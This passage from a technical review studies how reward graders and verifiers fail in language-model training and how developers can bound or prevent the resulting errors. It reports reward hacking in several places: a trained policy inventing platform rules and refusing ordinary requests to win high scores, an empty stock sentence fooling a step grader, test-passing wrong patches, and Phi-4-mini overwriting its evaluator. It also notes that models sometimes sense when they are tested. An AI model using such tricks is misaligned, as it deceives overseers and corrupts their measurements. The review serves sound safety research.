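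With graders that scored immediately, the policies' recorded rewards approached the maximum while their gold scores eventually fell. An audit would have revealed this gap. With graders that reasoned first, both rose. The gold scores climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster.

The researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same trick in all of them. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused and claimed the platform's rules forbade it. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal and an invented rule against that request. The gold labeller gave such answers high scores, even though its instructions already contained safeguards against manipulation. It still missed the trick after the researchers rewrote those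 instructions to target it.

The trick also worked on a different judge and a different kind of task. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers, this small policy beat the baseline model 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Policies trained from two other models did worse.

The grader's agreement with the gold labeller did not predict that this policy would fool both. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the reasoning grader used to train the policy scored 85.9, while the largest grader that scored without reasoning first reached 87.8. A reasoning grader of the same size that had not learned from the gold labeller's reasoning scored 85.1, but policies trained with it fooled only the grader. Copying the gold labeller's reasoning may have given the grader the same weaknesses, so that answers that fooled one also fooled the other.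 A gold labeller should therefore differ from the grader as much as possible. In this case, people who read the answers immediately noticed the problem that both models had missed.

Errors in gold labels do not always harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by X. Chen and colleagues that checks the policy's most common answer by translating it into the formal language Lean and looking for a proof. About 15% of the answers that pass this check are wrong, most likely because a valid proof can be of a statement that differs from the original problem. Policies trained this way still performed about as well as those trained with correct answer keys, averaging 35.40 and 35.56 respectively in one comparison. The errors were apparently hard for the policy to exploit, at least in runs of that length.

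### Audits that the agent can predict

An audit also fails if the agent can tell when it is being audited. Language models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. This does not prove that they behave differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour on a recognisable test set weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

Random audits of ordinary training responses are less exposed to this problem. The developer can wait until the policy finishes a response before choosing at random whether to audit it, so the prompt can't reveal whether an audit will happen. Even if the agent knows that 5% of its responses will be audited, it gains nothing, because a bad response that fools the grader earns 1 without an audit and −19 with one, which averages zero.

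That balance depends on the stated audit probability being correct for every response. Suppose reviewers often skip long answers, so the real chance of auditing one is 1%, but the developer still divides by 0.05. A bad long answer that fools the grader then earns 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.80 on average, almost as much as a good one. Training will favour long answers because they score well, even if the agent does not understand the audit.

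## Bounding the error when gold labels are missing

An audit needs someone who can tell good responses from bad ones. Sometimes nobody can, or the developer can't afford someone who can. The developer then has to assume values for what the audit would have measured and work out which conclusions hold across a range of such values.

### What recorded rewards leave open

Suppose a developer knows only that the grader accepts 56% of careful answers and 68% of persuasive ones. If the grader treats both kinds alike, accepting 5% of bad answers and rejecting 10% of good ones, then careful answers are right 60% of the time and persuasive ones about 74%. But the grader would also accept 68% of persuasive answers if only 40% of them were right and it accepted half of the bad ones and 95% of the good ones. Grading more answers would make the 56% and 68% more precise, but would not show which explanation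 is right. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the true rates.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that monitoring all of training cannot reveal which accepted responses are bad if the grader is fixed and never rejects a good response. The monitor has access to every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters and gradients. Training uses only the verdicts, so this record would be the same whichever accepted responses were really good. An alarm for accepted errors would therefore go off just as often if there were none. No adjustment based on this record, including a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of good responses.

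The proof covers every way of dividing the accepted responses into right and wrong. A person who reads the responses can rule out most of these divisions, but doing so means supplying gold labels.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only for those two. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The model had been exposed to the exploit before GRPO, since 30% of its earlier training examples used it.

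Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had proved a similar limit for agents that act over many steps. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The recorded reward may depend on the state and its true reward. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true rewards. Under their no-free-lunch theorem, if any true rewards and any pattern of corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

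The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a state worth 0.9 is worth 0.1. The corruption differs between the two worlds so that the recorded rewards match, and the agent therefore acts the same way in both. Let H and L be the highest and lowest total true reward that any policy could earn over t steps. An agent that earns g in one world earns t − g in the mirror world, where the best possible total is t − L. Its regrets in the two worlds, H − g and g − L, add up to H − L, so the larger is at least (H − L)/2.

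The same trade-off applies to persuasive and careful answers. Suppose one kind is right 60% of the time and the other 40%, but the agent can't tell which from the recorded rewards. If careful answers are better, an agent that always answers persuasively loses 20 percentage points of accuracy. An agent that chooses between them by coin toss loses 10 points whichever kind is better, and no rule has a better worst case.

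Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any link between recorded and true reward. Their other negative result is more troubling because it holds under generous assumptions: at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. An agent that treats recorded rewards purely as evidence about true ones can still do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its worst-case regret is 0.99 per step. The agent settles in the state that looks best and cannot learn whether that state is corrupt.

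### Quantitative bias analysis

When epidemiologists cannot measure error rates, they state what they assume the rates to be and calculate the results those assumptions imply. Brown, Hunnicutt and colleagues (2024) describe this practice, called quantitative bias analysis, in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*. The assumed error rates are called bias parameters. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a software review, emphasises that these parameters cannot be estimated from the observed data. For a misclassified outcome, the analysis has four steps.

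1. Choose the error rates. Nondifferential error needs one sensitivity and one specificity, while differential error in a comparison of two groups needs a pair for each group. The values can come from a validation study, earlier research or expert judgment.
2. Correct the recorded results with those rates, using the Rogan–Gladen formula or an equivalent.
3. Repeat with other values, either over a grid or by drawing them at random from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each value is.
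4. Report how the conclusion changes.

Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* recommends adding ordinary sampling error to each corrected estimate, because otherwise the final interval reflects only uncertainty about the error rates.

*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a recent evaluation of software that reads brain scans, used radiologists' consensus as its gold standard. Because that consensus might itself be wrong, the evaluation recalculated the software's accuracy over a grid of nine combinations of error rates, then for 50,000 random draws. Some draws implied a negative number of patients. The evaluation discarded these and reported how many draws remained, because a prior that often produces impossible results fits the data poorly.

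The table applies the method to persuasive answers. It keeps the other error rates from the example, so careful answers have a corrected success rate of 60%.

| Assumed false-positive rate on persuasive answers | Corrected success rate of persuasive answers | Lead over careful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | +12 points |
| 10% | 68% | +8 points |
| 20% | 64% | +4 points |
| 27.5% | 60% | 0 |
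| 40% | 51% | −9 points |
| 50% | 40% | −20 points |

The ranking reverses once the false-positive rate exceeds the tipping point of 27.5%, at which the corrected success rates tie when the recorded rates are held fixed. The earlier figure of 30% was the false-positive rate at which the recorded success rates tied when the true rates were held fixed.

If the developer considers every false-positive rate from 0% to 50% equally likely, 45% of rates drawn from that range reverse the ranking. The median corrected lead for persuasive answers is about 1 point, with 95% of draws between −18 and +11. These results depend heavily on the prior. With an upper limit of 30%, only 8% of draws would reverse the ranking. With an upper limit of 100%, 32% of draws would imply an impossible success rate, and 60% of the rest would reverse the ranking.

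The choice between differential and nondifferential error matters even more. If the developer assumes the same error rates for both kinds of answer, no draw with a positive J can reverse their ranking, because both get the same order-preserving correction. Running both versions is therefore worthwhile. For example, *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* corrected people's reports of their diets once under nondifferential error and twice under differential error.

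A tipping point can be calculated without a prior for the rate in question. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* calculated how much unrecorded stress the comparison group would need to have for the results to be compatible with a true risk increase of 20%, 30% or 50%. Readers could then judge whether that much was plausible. In the example, the tipping point of 27.5% is well within the range of rates measured for graders. The language-model grader on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, and people in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues accepted more than 40% of wrong answers even before training. But the tipping point depends on the other assumed rates. It would be 20% if the grader never rejected a good persuasive answer, and 35% if it rejected a tenth of them.

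### Why a prior misleads after training

After training, the error rate is that of a policy the algorithm selected for its high recorded reward, but a prior treats the rate as if it were drawn at random.

Suppose a policy could adopt any of five persuasive styles that are equally good and have equal false-negative rates. Their false-positive rates are drawn independently and uniformly from 0% to 50%. Training favours the style with the highest recorded reward, which is the one with the highest false-positive rate. The chance that this rate exceeds 27.5% is 1 − 0.55⁵, or 95%, compared with 45% for a style picked at random.

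Real styles also differ in merit, so training selects partly for merit. If merit and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winning style's recorded advantage over the typical style is error.

Earlier measurements do not solve the problem if they were made on different responses. A prior restricted to within 10 points of the 41% that Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured on the story questions before training would have ruled out the 65% they found afterwards. Columbia Public Health notes that researchers have not agreed on how to construct priors, and that relying too heavily on past studies or experts can introduce bias.

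Brown and colleagues describe leaving a parameter unspecified instead and calculating the result at its most extreme values. In the example, the false-positive rate on persuasive answers could then be anything up to 68%, and their lead anywhere from −60 to +12 points. The developer gets a useful range only by ruling out some of the ways training could have changed the policy.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

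Suppose the developer once checked the starting policy's responses against gold labels and found that the grader misjudged 1% of them. If training makes no response more than c times as likely as before, it cannot make any set of responses more than c times as likely. This applies to the set the grader misjudges, so the grader is now wrong on at most c% of responses. The bound holds whatever the policy has learned to exploit, provided the grader and the prompts stay the same.

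Best-of-N selection satisfies this condition. It draws N responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. A response can be selected only if it is drawn, so its probability of being selected is at most N times its probability under the starting policy. With N = 16, an error rate of 1% can therefore rise to at most 16%. The error rate comes close to this bound if misjudged responses always get the top score, because the chance of drawing at least one in 16 draws is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%.

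A developer can use the cap to show that an improvement is real. With scores of 0 and 1, the average recorded reward differs from the average true reward by at most the disagreement rate. If best-of-16 raises recorded success from 60% to 80%, true success was at most 61% before (60% + 1%) and is at least 64% now (80% − 16%). But the developer has to allow for uncertainty in the 1%. Even if 300 gold labels revealed no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

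Other training methods do not limit each response separately, but the developer can measure the policy's overall movement by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, and its unit is the nat. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of responses can rise by at most √(KL/2).

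A sharper bound uses the original error rate. If that was 1% and the new rate is e, then

e log(e/0.01) + (1 − e) log((1 − e)/0.99) ≤ KL

| KL divergence | Largest rise under the square-root bound | Highest error rate under the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 10 points | 3.6% |
| 0.5 nats | 50 points | 22% |
| 1.8 nats (best-of-16) | 96 points | 55% |
| 8.0 nats (best-of-8,192) | No limit | No limit |

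The last two rows use the usual formula for best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N. The square-root bound becomes empty at 2 nats, which best-of-N passes at N = 20. The sharper bound becomes empty at 4.6 nats, and the bound on individual responses becomes empty at N = 100. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses N up to 8,192, far beyond all three limits.

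Training with a KL penalty guarantees only a loose limit on how far the policy moves. In the usual objective, described by Liu and colleagues, the policy maximises its average reward minus τ times the KL divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under this objective can move by up to 1/τ nats, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. Guaranteeing a limit of 0.5 nats would need a τ of 2, which makes the penalty for moving one nat twice the whole range of the reward. Without the penalty, as in Rad and colleagues' experiments, no such bound applies.

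### Choosing at random among the high scorers

Quantilisation limits how far the policy can move by having the agent pick at random from the options that score near the top. Suppose a developer draws 16 responses and picks one of the best four at random. No response becomes more than 16/4 = 4 times as likely as before, so an original error rate of 1% can rise to at most 4%, compared with at most 16% for best-of-16. The recorded score is usually lower than with best-of-16.

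Everitt and colleagues analysed a version in which the agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with a recorded reward above a threshold. They assume that few states are corrupt, that the agent can stay in any state, and that true rewards are spread out so that, for example, at least a tenth of states are worth 0.9 or more. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is 0.968. At least 3.2% of states meet it, so at most about one in 32 of those can be corrupt. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.94, so its regret is no more than 0.06. Under similar assumptions, the agent that maximised recorded reward could have a regret close to 1.

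Ordinary random exploration does not give this protection, because if many actions lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks actions at random will usually end up there. Everitt and colleagues also extended quantilisation to agents that cannot stay in one state, but they call that version impractical because it has to evaluate every possible policy.

Repeated selection is a serious problem for language models because the ratios multiply each time the developer trains the policy on the selected responses and selects again. A limit of 4% after one round becomes 16% after two and 64% after three. After four rounds the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer bounds the error.

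Aouad and colleagues tested a related way to soften selection, weighting each response by an exponential function that rises with its score. The best true score they could reach grew with the amount of training data much as it did under best-of-N. This result is evidence about performance but does not test quantilisation's guarantee.

### Pessimistic rewards

A pessimistic reward subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so that the policy gains less from responses the reward model may overrate. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for this to work with best-of-N, the penalty must be small on typical responses and large on unusual ones, so that the lowered score never exceeds the true reward but stays close to it for good responses.

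*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives such a penalty by taking the lowest reward within a confidence region, assuming that the reward is a linear function of a response's measured features. The penalty then increases as those features move away from what was common before reinforcement learning.

Such a penalty helps if the responses that fool the grader are unusual for the starting policy. The false refusals in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, each followed by a note praising the refusal, would probably qualify. A confident tone would not, because the starting policy already uses it often. Egashira and colleagues found that common triggers, which the penalty is least likely to catch, could do the most damage.

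The developer also needs to know what was typical in the data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons between responses without fitting a separate reward model. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), one earlier pessimistic version of DPO assumed that the compared responses came from the reference policy, and another needed a policy that gave no response a much higher probability than the data did. The paper's method removes both requirements.

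### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining their scores come from one formula:

pessimistic reward = −β log(average of e^(−score/β))

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty. When β is very large, the formula gives the plain average, and when β is close to zero, it gives the lowest score. In between, it subtracts roughly the variance divided by 2β from the average, which is exact if the scores are normally distributed. Using the average therefore assumes that disagreement between the models doesn't matter, while using the lowest score assumes that the model that gave it is right.

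Suppose four models each give a careful answer 0.6, while three of them give a persuasive answer 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.1. The persuasive answer wins on average score, with 0.70. Its pessimistic reward with β = 0.5 is 0.56 and its lowest score is 0.1, so it loses under either of those rules. But if all four models gave it 0.9, every rule would return 0.9.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every response's true quality were lower by some amount and every judge's error higher by the same amount, the scores would not change. Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between judges, and averaging already reduces those.

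The size of the shared part of the error determines how much an ensemble can help. If the errors of n judges have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because they measured the errors against another model, and that model's mistakes look like an error shared by all the judges.

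Another test compared ways of combining five judges on 120 school mathematics problems. For each problem, a small model wrote 32 answers and the ensemble chose one. Averaging the judges' scores led to a correct choice 10.0% of the time. Using the lowest score and penalizing disagreement each led to one 10.8% of the time, a difference well within chance. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Only about 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the ensemble often had no correct answer to choose.

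An ensemble also failed to stop exploitation in a training experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from the average judgment of four models from different developers. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then fell with further training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained, so the panel was not fully independent of the policy.

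### Overoptimisation since 2023

Researchers use the term overoptimisation for cases where the recorded reward keeps rising but the true reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard measurements in 2023, using a fixed reward model instead of human judges as the gold standard. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell, according to Aouad and colleagues. Gao and colleagues also found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

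The 2023 study did not produce a clear rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive one in a simplified model where responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards. The gain in average true reward is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimising further is useful only until K reaches about the logarithm of pM.

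To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on them. The best gold score grew very slowly with the data, as predicted. In the main test, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, which was too close to √log M to distinguish between them. The gold standard was again a model, and they selected among existing responses without training a policy.

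The formula also shows how much gain a developer could give up by relying on divergence bounds. With 1,000 relevant comparisons, the data could support about 7.6 nats of optimisation and a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations. A developer who stopped at 0.5 nats could gain at most one standard deviation, and the square-root bound would still allow a 50-point rise in error.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also weakens the case for using a reward model's accuracy to predict how well it will hold up in training. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. The correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance was 0.75 under best-of-N but 0.61 under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies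 that performed quite differently.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that the more accurate judge often produced the worse policy. They trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, some by reasoning first and others by answering immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher gold ratings. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. An untrained version of that judge produced a policy with a rating of 542 at the same step.

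That comparison may favour the immediate judges. The gold standard was also a model that answered immediately, and it had learned the same way, so it may share some of their errors. A limited follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. The gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of the human-written story pairs, but Raychev and colleagues had no human ratings of the trained policies' stories.

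## Separating the judgment from the action

Audits and bias analyses deal with a grader's errors after they occur. Medical trials also try to prevent differential error by hiding each patient's treatment from the person who assesses the outcome. This is harder with an agent's grader, which often has to read the action to judge it.

### Assessors who don't know the treatment

An assessor who can't tell which treatment a patient received can't favour one arm of the trial on that basis. A blinded assessor may still misjudge many patients, but knowledge of the treatment no longer makes the error rates differ between arms. Blinding can fail if the treatment leaves a visible trace, such as ceramic material that shows up on an X-ray.

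*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured how results change when assessors aren't blinded. It covered 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor had both judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Nearly all the patients had both assessments, so differences between patients can't explain much of the difference between the blinded and unblinded results.

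A trial's odds ratio is the odds of failure under treatment divided by the odds under control. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), which made the treatments look better. Suppose half of the control patients fail and a blinded assessor records failure in 45% of treated patients. At that ratio, an unblinded assessor would record failure in about 34% of treated patients, so the benefit would appear to be 16 percentage points instead of 5.

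| | Failures recorded by blinded assessors | Failures recorded by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment arms | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Control arms | 686 | 563 | −18% |

The unblinded assessors were lenient with everyone, but about twice as lenient with treated patients. In the trials with the necessary data, the blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Yet reclassifying a median of only 3% of a trial's patients would have removed the bias, because most disagreements cancelled out.

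The ratio for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. In one trial, which compared oral and intravenous versions of a drug, the unblinded assessors strongly favoured the older, intravenous one. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using 0.64 as a correction factor.

A later study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), compared trials with and without blinded assessors in the same meta-analyses and found no average effect. In 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). Differences in allocation concealment can't easily explain this result. The unblinded trials were less likely to have concealed the allocation of patients properly, and poor concealment tends to exaggerate effects, so it should have made those trials look more biased. Mistakes about which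 trials were blinded might explain part of the result, because the researchers often had to infer blinding from phrases such as "double blind", and misclassifying trials shrinks the measured difference between the two groups.

Reviews of this literature mostly support the earlier finding for subjective outcomes. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) surveys 41 studies and reports a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes, which it rates as high-certainty evidence. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01 from four studies that analysed objective and subjective outcomes together, which could hide an effect on the subjective ones. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates comparisons within trials as moderate-certainty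 evidence and comparisons between trials as low-certainty evidence.

Comparisons within trials are more direct because both sets of assessors judge the same patients, but trials with two sets of assessors are not typical. Most of the 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure and had outcomes that required judgment. An average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would fit both main estimates. There is good evidence that unblinded assessors can favour a treatment, but it doesn't reliably predict how much they will do so in a new trial.

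Analysis can reliably correct such bias afterwards if blinded assessors have rechecked enough randomly chosen patients, although *Blinding in Clinical Trials* states that no analysis can. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that rechecking a subsample has too little statistical power. When the median bias depends on two or three patients, a recheck of one patient in five will often include none of them. A developer who can audit thousands of responses has less reason to worry about statistical power.

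### What a grader can be blind to

The simplest kind of blinding hides a response's source. Hiding the source did not protect the evaluators in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, because the answers themselves were persuasive.

In a clinical trial, the treatment and the outcome are usually separate. Someone who has never seen the operating notes can judge the result of a surgery months later from a photograph of the wound. But a written answer is both the action and the thing being judged, so hiding all of it would leave nothing to grade. A developer can hide only parts of the answer, and has to decide which parts don't affect its merit.

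For mathematics, the developer can pass only the final answer to the grader. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for a grader based on Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. A program that extracts the final answer would extract nothing from a response that contains only a colon. Extraction also introduces errors. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of correct rewrites, and for one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Converting answers to a standard format before comparing them would remove many of these false negatives.

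Developers can standardise other cues too, by requiring answers of a fixed length, stripping out headings and bold type, or deleting opening phrases. In puzzles where a model had to infer a general rule from examples, the checker tested only the model's label for each example. Some trained models listed the labels without finding a rule, one of them on up to 74% of hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that an "isomorphic" checker, which uses versions of a problem with the same logical structure, kept the recorded reward close to the true one. Changing the names defeats a memorised list of labels without affecting a correct rule.

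### Grading a rephrased version

Confident wording is harder to remove because it appears throughout the answer. One option is to have another model rewrite the answer in plain language and grade the rewritten version. If the rewriting preserves the meaning, any change in score must come from the style.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used this to find out what a policy had learned. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Style seemed to have almost no effect on the scores these models gave to a fixed set of solutions. When GPT-4o rephrased the solutions, the average score changed by 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

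They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The grader was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, a smaller version of one they had tested on fixed solutions. The table shows its average scores on problems from the next year's competition.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
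| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to style and the rest to content. But accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%, so most of the remaining gain did not come from correct solutions. The policy had probably also learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning, which rephrasing would neither correct nor simplify.

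The 43% comes from one small policy and one grader. The comparison also left out rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, so rephrasing itself may account for some of the drop. The fixed-solution test suggests this part would be small, but it used the 7-billion-parameter version of the grader. Even so, the difference between 0.02 and 0.169 suggests a test for style bias on ordinary answers can miss a bias that training will exploit.

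Rephrasing would not have helped with a second grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This grader looks for the first wrong step, and the policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error, so it earned a perfect score, and any faithful paraphrase would be just as empty. The same grader had resisted a deliberate search for strings of text that raise its score. On the small Skywork grader, that search raised the average score on eight new faulty solutions from 0.305 to 0.924.

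Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions only after training, but a developer could grade rephrased answers throughout training. In the example of careful and persuasive answers, perfect rephrasing would make the grader treat persuasive answers as it treats careful ones, which would put careful answers 17 points ahead instead of 12 behind. If rephrasing worked on only some persuasive answers, regardless of their merit, it would have to work on more than about 41% of them for careful answers to score higher.

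However, the rewriting model becomes part of the grader, and the policy can learn to exploit it. For example, the rewriting model might fix a wrong step without flagging it, which would earn the policy credit for reasoning it didn't do. Training would also favour any misleading content that survives the rewriting, such as an invented citation.

### What a blinded grader misses

A grader that sees less may be less accurate but better for training, so choosing a grader by overall accuracy can be a mistake. Suppose the developer hides so much that the grader accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones, with the same error rates for careful and persuasive answers. On an equal mix of good and bad answers, its accuracy is 75%, compared with 80% for the grader that sees everything. But it accepts 60% of careful answers and 50% of persuasive ones, which ranks them correctly, while the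 grader that sees everything puts persuasive answers 12 points ahead.

However, J is only 0.5 for both kinds of answer, whereas the original grader had a J of 0.85 on careful ones. The policy would therefore learn more slowly which careful answers are right.

A grader also can't penalise a feature that is hidden from it. A checker that sees only the final answer accepts a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning. Confident wording may be a fault too, since a wrong answer that admits doubt does less harm than one that doesn't. If the developer hides the wording from the grader, the policy loses any incentive to express doubt honestly. In the software-installation example by Lang and colleagues, the assistant could hide its errors because the grader had only a partial view, and a developer who blinds a grader creates a similar opportunity on purpose. Blinding is therefore safest for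 features that couldn't matter to the designer, such as which model wrote the answer.

### Checking a result instead of an account of it

When an agent acts on something outside its answer, the developer can separate the judgment from the action, as a trial does. A urine test measures how much sodium a person has excreted, regardless of what they say about their diet. Similarly, a developer can check whether an agent booked a ticket by querying the booking system instead of reading the agent's message, so a persuasive message doesn't change the score.

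The check still has to cover everything the designer cares about. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that looked for wrong software patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It found one for 28.5% of the problems it tried. Proof checkers such as Lean have a similar gap, since they can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. When agents built on 13 leading models were scored by script-based graders of tool use, their exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. In one study, tightening such graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks.

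Many written answers have no result that a developer can check in time. The value of medical advice or a legal argument may not become clear for years, if ever. An agent that acts in the world can also sometimes tamper with the check, as Phi-4-mini did when it overwrote its evaluator. The next method addresses that problem.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes asking for feedback on a different action from the one the agent carries out. A supervisor can safely prevent tampering by rating each action before the agent takes it, but then the agent has to wait for every rating. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection without the wait. In its policy-gradient version, each training step works as follows.

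1. The agent observes the current situation, s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy, an action a to carry out and a query k to ask about.
3. It carries out a, which may alter the feedback system.
4. The supervisor rates k, and the agent receives that rating, d, through the possibly altered system.
5. Training makes k more or less probable according to d. It does not use d to judge a.

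The update to the policy's parameters, θ, is

new θ = θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

where α is the learning rate and π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k in situation s. Ordinary training on approval is the special case in which k and a are always the same action.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount, c, to the rating of any query. The rating is then d = δ + c, where δ is the supervisor's real approval of k. Since a and k are independent, so are c and k, and the average update is proportional to

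average of δ∇ log π(k | s) + (average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k | s))

The last average is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others. Tampering with the feedback system therefore doesn't change the average update.

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. The agent currently chooses each action half of the time.

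| | Average rating, ordinary training | Average rating, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 5 |

Under decoupled approval, tampering adds an average of 5 points to the rating for each query, so work stays 1 point ahead. Tampering still makes each rating much noisier, since a query about work receives 1 or 11 depending on whether the agent tampered.

Work can still average a higher rating than tampering when the corruption is not additive. If tampering replaced every rating with 10, work would average 5.5 and tampering 5. The gap shrinks in proportion to how often the agent tampers, and if it always tampered, the ratings would carry no information.

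The method also needs accurate approval. Because the agent considers only the immediate rating, the supervisor has to account for an action's long-term consequences. Decoupling makes this harder, since the supervisor has to imagine the consequences of an action that the agent may never take.

### Tests in a simulated room

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change its own reward by pushing them. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then open a door to reach a large apple worth 10. A network trained on the true rewards served as the supervisor and did not account for tampering. The table shows the share of episodes with tampering and the average true score, from two runs of each method.

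| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with immediate approval, which removes the incentive to set up later opportunities to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that could gain nothing by tampering. In a version that used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

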